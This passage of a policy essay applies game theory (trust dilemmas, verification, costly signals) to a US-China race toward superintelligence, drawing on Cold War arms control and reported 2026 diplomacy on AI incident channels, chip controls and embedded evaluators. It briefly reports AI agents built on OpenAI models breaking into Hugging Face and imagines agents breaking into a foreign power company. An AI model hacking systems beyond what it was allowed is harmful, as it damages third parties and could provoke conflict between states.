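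Suppose the winner gets 100 and the other country 20. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Accelerating alone therefore raises its average payoff by 24 (0.3 × 80), not counting the shared loss. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
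| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 26 | −4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10, but at 40 it becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. A country should then keep to the baseline if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to do so, because the required confidence is the private gain divided by the shared cost (24/40). A government that becomes more worried about AI puts the shared cost higher, so it needs less trust in its rival to keep to the baseline, even if its opinion of that rival hasn't changed.

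The model assumes that both governments consider the dangers equally serious. If Washington put the shared cost at 40 and Beijing put it at 10, Washington would want a deal and Beijing would be tempted to exploit it. Talks about the risks of AI could therefore matter even without producing limits, provided they changed the less worried government's view of the dangers.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any round, and each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other does so once. With a shared cost of 10, and ignoring anything the countries earn before AGI arrives, this threat keeps both at the baseline if the chance of arrival is below about 42 percent a round. Above that, a country that cheats is too likely to win the race before the punishment hurts it. The same two governments might therefore hold back while AGI looks distant but accelerate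 once it looks close. The threat also works only if each can see what the other is doing.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. But he too finds that risks shared by everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

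Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so doubtful that the winner would benefit. The winner might lose control of its system, or the few people who controlled the system might overthrow the country's democracy. They accept that a frightened state could still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they go ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower their estimate of the chance that China will build it to below 10 percent.

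### How much trust does restraint need?

In a simpler example of a trust dilemma, each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that a state's rival will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* to that state and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good as racing when *p* is two-thirds or more.

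Verification can make being cheated less harmful, because the victim finds out in time to limit the damage. It can also make cheating less profitable, because the victim resumes its own programme and the cheater ends up in an ordinary race, with a payoff of 2.

| | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 0 | 67 percent |
| Same, with verification that limits the victim's loss | 3 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
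| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Same, with a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat in time | 3.5 | 1 | 67 percent |
| Same, with an 80 percent chance | 2.6 | 1.6 | 22 percent |

In the prisoner's dilemma, detecting cheating can make agreement possible, but reducing the victim's loss cannot, because each side would still prefer racing alone (5) to mutual restraint (4). Once the chance of timely detection exceeds one in three, trying to race alone is worth less than 4 on average, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Even two states that would both like to win alone can then reach an agreement, but only if the victim would respond to cheating, which Iklé thought governments often fail to do.

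In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the country's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Bessent was describing how bad it would be to lose. That means Washington would need more trust in China before holding back, but it doesn't show that Washington would rather win alone than have both countries stop.

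President Trump has come closer to describing a prisoner's dilemma. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at a press conference on 20 November, using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence". But he also worried there that the technology "may be too super". A Chinese analyst could find evidence for either game in these remarks.

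### When does a gesture reassure?

An exploitative state loses nothing by making promises, so Kydd argues that a gesture builds trust only if such a state would be unlikely to make it. He calls this kind of gesture a costly signal.

A step that burdens B does not by itself show that B is trustworthy. Suppose the step persuades A to hold back. A trustworthy B also holds back and gets 4 instead of 2, while an exploitative B keeps racing and gets 5 instead of 2. If the step burdens both types equally, the exploitative B has more to gain from taking it.

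- If the step costs either kind of state 1, both will take it and A learns nothing.
- If it costs either kind 2.5, a trustworthy B would end up with 1.5 and refuse, while an exploitative B would end up with 2.5 and accept. The expense screens out the wrong state.
- If it costs a trustworthy B 1 but an exploitative B 3.5, only the trustworthy B will take it.

The step therefore has to give up something that an exploitative state needs much more than a trustworthy one does. Few real steps distinguish the two perfectly. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B is trustworthy, and that 90 percent of trustworthy states would take a certain step but only 30 percent of exploitative ones would. If B takes it, A's confidence that B is trustworthy should rise to 75 percent, which is enough for restraint in the basic trust dilemma.

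Mikhail Gorbachev's first gestures persuaded few people in Washington. In August 1985, five months after he became Soviet leader, he suspended nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could resume testing at any time, as it did in February 1987.

Gorbachev's later steps were harder to dismiss. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In 1988 it began to withdraw from Afghanistan. That December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units equipped for crossing rivers under fire. The Soviet Union could spare those units if it only meant to defend its own territory,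 but would badly need them to invade western Europe.

Even so, the evidence was not conclusive. Brent Scowcroft, who became the American national security adviser in January 1989, suspected that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space to revive the Soviet economy. The cuts saved money, which would have appealed to an exploitative leader too. The Soviet Union gave stronger evidence later in 1989, when it let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

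Gorbachev could take these risks partly because the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons. If the West had exploited his concessions, he would have lost influence, but nobody would have invaded. A government can concede much less if it thinks a rival's lead in AI could be fatal.

Small first steps, which diplomats often suggest, give an exploiter an easy way to look trustworthy. Suppose two states first try restraint on a tenth of what is at stake. An exploitative B that behaves well here gives up only 0.1, a tenth of the difference between its payoffs of 5 for cheating and 4 for restraint. If this wins A's trust, B can gain 2.7 by cheating on the rest. Small steps can still create the offices and procedures that a bigger agreement will need, but B's good behaviour during them is weak evidence that A can trust it.

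### Can uncertainty open the way to an agreement?

Costly signals make one state surer about another. But in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that arms-control agreements often become possible when states grow less sure of each other. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

The uncertainty Vaynman describes comes from domestic politics. A new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest may alter a state's foreign policy, so other governments become less sure of their old opinion of it, even if they don't know whether the change is for the better. She sets out two ways this uncertainty can lead to an agreement.

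- Hedging: states that had trusted each other enough to rely on an informal understanding begin to have doubts. They write the understanding down and add light monitoring, such as reports on their own activities.
- Risking: states that had expected each other to cheat, and so had no agreement, begin to think cooperation might work. They try it, but only with intensive monitoring.

The trust dilemma shows why the two cases need different levels of monitoring. Suppose A thought B only 10 percent likely to reciprocate, and a change of leader raises this to 40 percent. A still expects B to cheat, and without verification A would need 67 percent confidence to hold back. But inspections that raise A's payoff for holding back when B does not to 1.5 lower the requirement to 33 percent, so A can take the risk. In the opposite case, A's confidence falls from 90 to 65 percent. Light monitoring that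 raises the same payoff to only 0.5 lowers the requirement to 60 percent, so A can still hold back.

Vaynman opens with the INF negotiations. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle the remaining questions, above all how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty three months later, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably made the agreement possible.

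Kydd and Vaynman may both be right about this period. Gorbachev's arrival made American officials less sure that the Soviet Union would cheat, and his later sacrifices gave them evidence that it wouldn't. But domestic change can also destroy agreements, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 showed. Vaynman's claim is about the average effect of domestic change on the chance of an agreement, so a government can't use it to predict whether a particular election will help.

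American politics may now be giving Beijing some of this uncertainty. Voters in both parties opposed unchecked data-centre building in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technical outages. If Chinese leaders assumed that the United States would never accept limits on AI, they now have some reason to doubt it. Under Vaynman's theory, an agreement that began this way would need intensive monitoring.

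### What hotlines and rules at sea can do

Rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents long before they agree to limit their weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the first hotline. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet vessels in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow could check his claim.

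American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range in the 1960s, and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, each navy promised to keep clear of the other's formations, not to simulate attacks on its ships, and to signal before making certain manoeuvres. The navies also warned of exercises that might endanger shipping. Their officers met every year to review complaints, and kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

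The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, and it did not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to pass through Soviet waters.

In the illustrative model, arrangements such as hotlines reduce false alarms. If A sees something strange and B can explain it within an hour, A is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But a hotline does not lengthen B's breakout time or reveal a secret site, and B could use it to lie if it were cheating, so A still needs a way to check what B says.

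The United States and China have had a rough equivalent of the Incidents at Sea meetings since 1998. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their officers met during the week of the November 2026 summit to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. But China suspended the meetings during the crisis that followed the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. A channel for AI incidents would be of little use if either government closed it whenever relations worsened.

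### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have begun with talks and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. After President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the reporting channel. It wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

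Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. A similar break-in has already happened within the United States, where hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government.

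In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose limits on AI development, and said the two countries' interests would not always align.

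Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

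The official Chinese account is broadly similar. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China has also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its export-control list, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The measure would also keep Chinese technology from competitors.

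States that use similar language may mean different things by it. After the leaders' earlier summit in Beijing in May, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they used the term in different senses.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable. He may see no contradiction, since two governments can agree on rules without accepting a global regulator. But until they write the rules down, other governments can't tell what he has promised.

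The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The incident channel was still a plan when Bessent spoke on 10 November, and neither government's account of Shenzhen described it as working. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it is hard for either to accept limits.

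### How do chip export controls affect trust?

Washington tightened its chip export rules in mid-November, while the two governments were preparing to meet. Chinese organisations had been able to rent advanced processors in overseas data centres, and the new rules restrict this, according to TechRadar. Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under licence. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

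For Washington, these controls work like a limit on the Chinese programme that requires neither China's consent nor inspectors. If they slow China down, the United States has more time to respond to a breakout. Beijing may see them as an attempt to win alone. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

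The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is building its own industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. Trump conceded that if the United States won't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ). Once China can make its own, Washington can no longer threaten to cut off its supply if it cheats. Inspectors would also have to track chips from Chinese factories, which might give them less access than the few companies that dominate the trade today.

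### Which steps would reassure a suspicious rival?

The table compares the steps the two countries have taken or announced with two other possible steps. For each one, it shows whether an exploitative state would take it and which of the six conditions for waiting the step affects.

| Step | Would an exploitative state take it? | Effect on the six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Yes, because it costs very little | Helps with timely warning if A can check B's explanations |
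| Comparing ways to test models | Yes, if it keeps its best methods back | Could prepare for inspections |
| Human control of military decisions | Yes, while nobody checks | None directly, though it may prevent accidents |
| American chip controls | Yes, because they protect its lead | May give Washington more time to respond, but make limits less attractive to Beijing |
| China's proposed technology controls | Yes, for the same reason | May slow the spread of AI to third states |
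| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Perhaps, if its rival can't see the findings | Could improve warning and cover private firms |
| A cap on training runs that the rival can verify | Less likely | Could improve warning and leave more time to respond |

None of the steps the two governments have taken is a costly signal of restraint, because a government determined to win alone could take them all. The two possible steps could reveal more, but the evaluators would reveal more only if the rival could learn their findings.

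AI also has few clear equivalents of Gorbachev's river-crossing units. Ordinary commercial models need the largest data centres too. Shutting one down would therefore hurt an honest state almost as much as an exploitative one, so other states would learn little about which kind of state had shut it down.

A more informative step would restrict an activity that matters most to a state seeking dominance. For example, a government could stop its laboratories from using AI to do AI research without human involvement, while still letting them sell their existing models. This would slow an honest government somewhat, but it would deprive a government seeking a sudden, decisive lead of its best way to get one. However, the rival would have to be able to verify the restriction, and restrictions on software are much harder to verify than the closure of a building.

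### Could AI companies help?

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from AI developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control of superintelligence (VOA).

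These appeals suggest that some people close to the technology think racing would seriously harm all sides. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a government that came to agree with them would need less trust to hold back. But the companies also have commercial motives. A leading developer might welcome a slower pace because it would preserve its lead, so a rival government may see these appeals as another attempt to win.

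Verification has to cover private firms, and evaluators embedded in them could detect what satellites and power meters cannot, including whether a firm has automated its research. But Chinese officials would learn nothing from evaluators who reported only to the firm or to Washington, and they might distrust reports that an American body chose to publish. American officials would have the same doubts about evaluators in China.

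The American and Chinese governments could start with AI models that anyone can download. Evaluators from each country could test the same model separately, compare their results and find out why they differed. This would expose no secret weights or data centres. It would reveal little about either government's intentions, but it would show whether the two sides could agree on what counts as a dangerous ability before they had to judge one in each other's laboratories.
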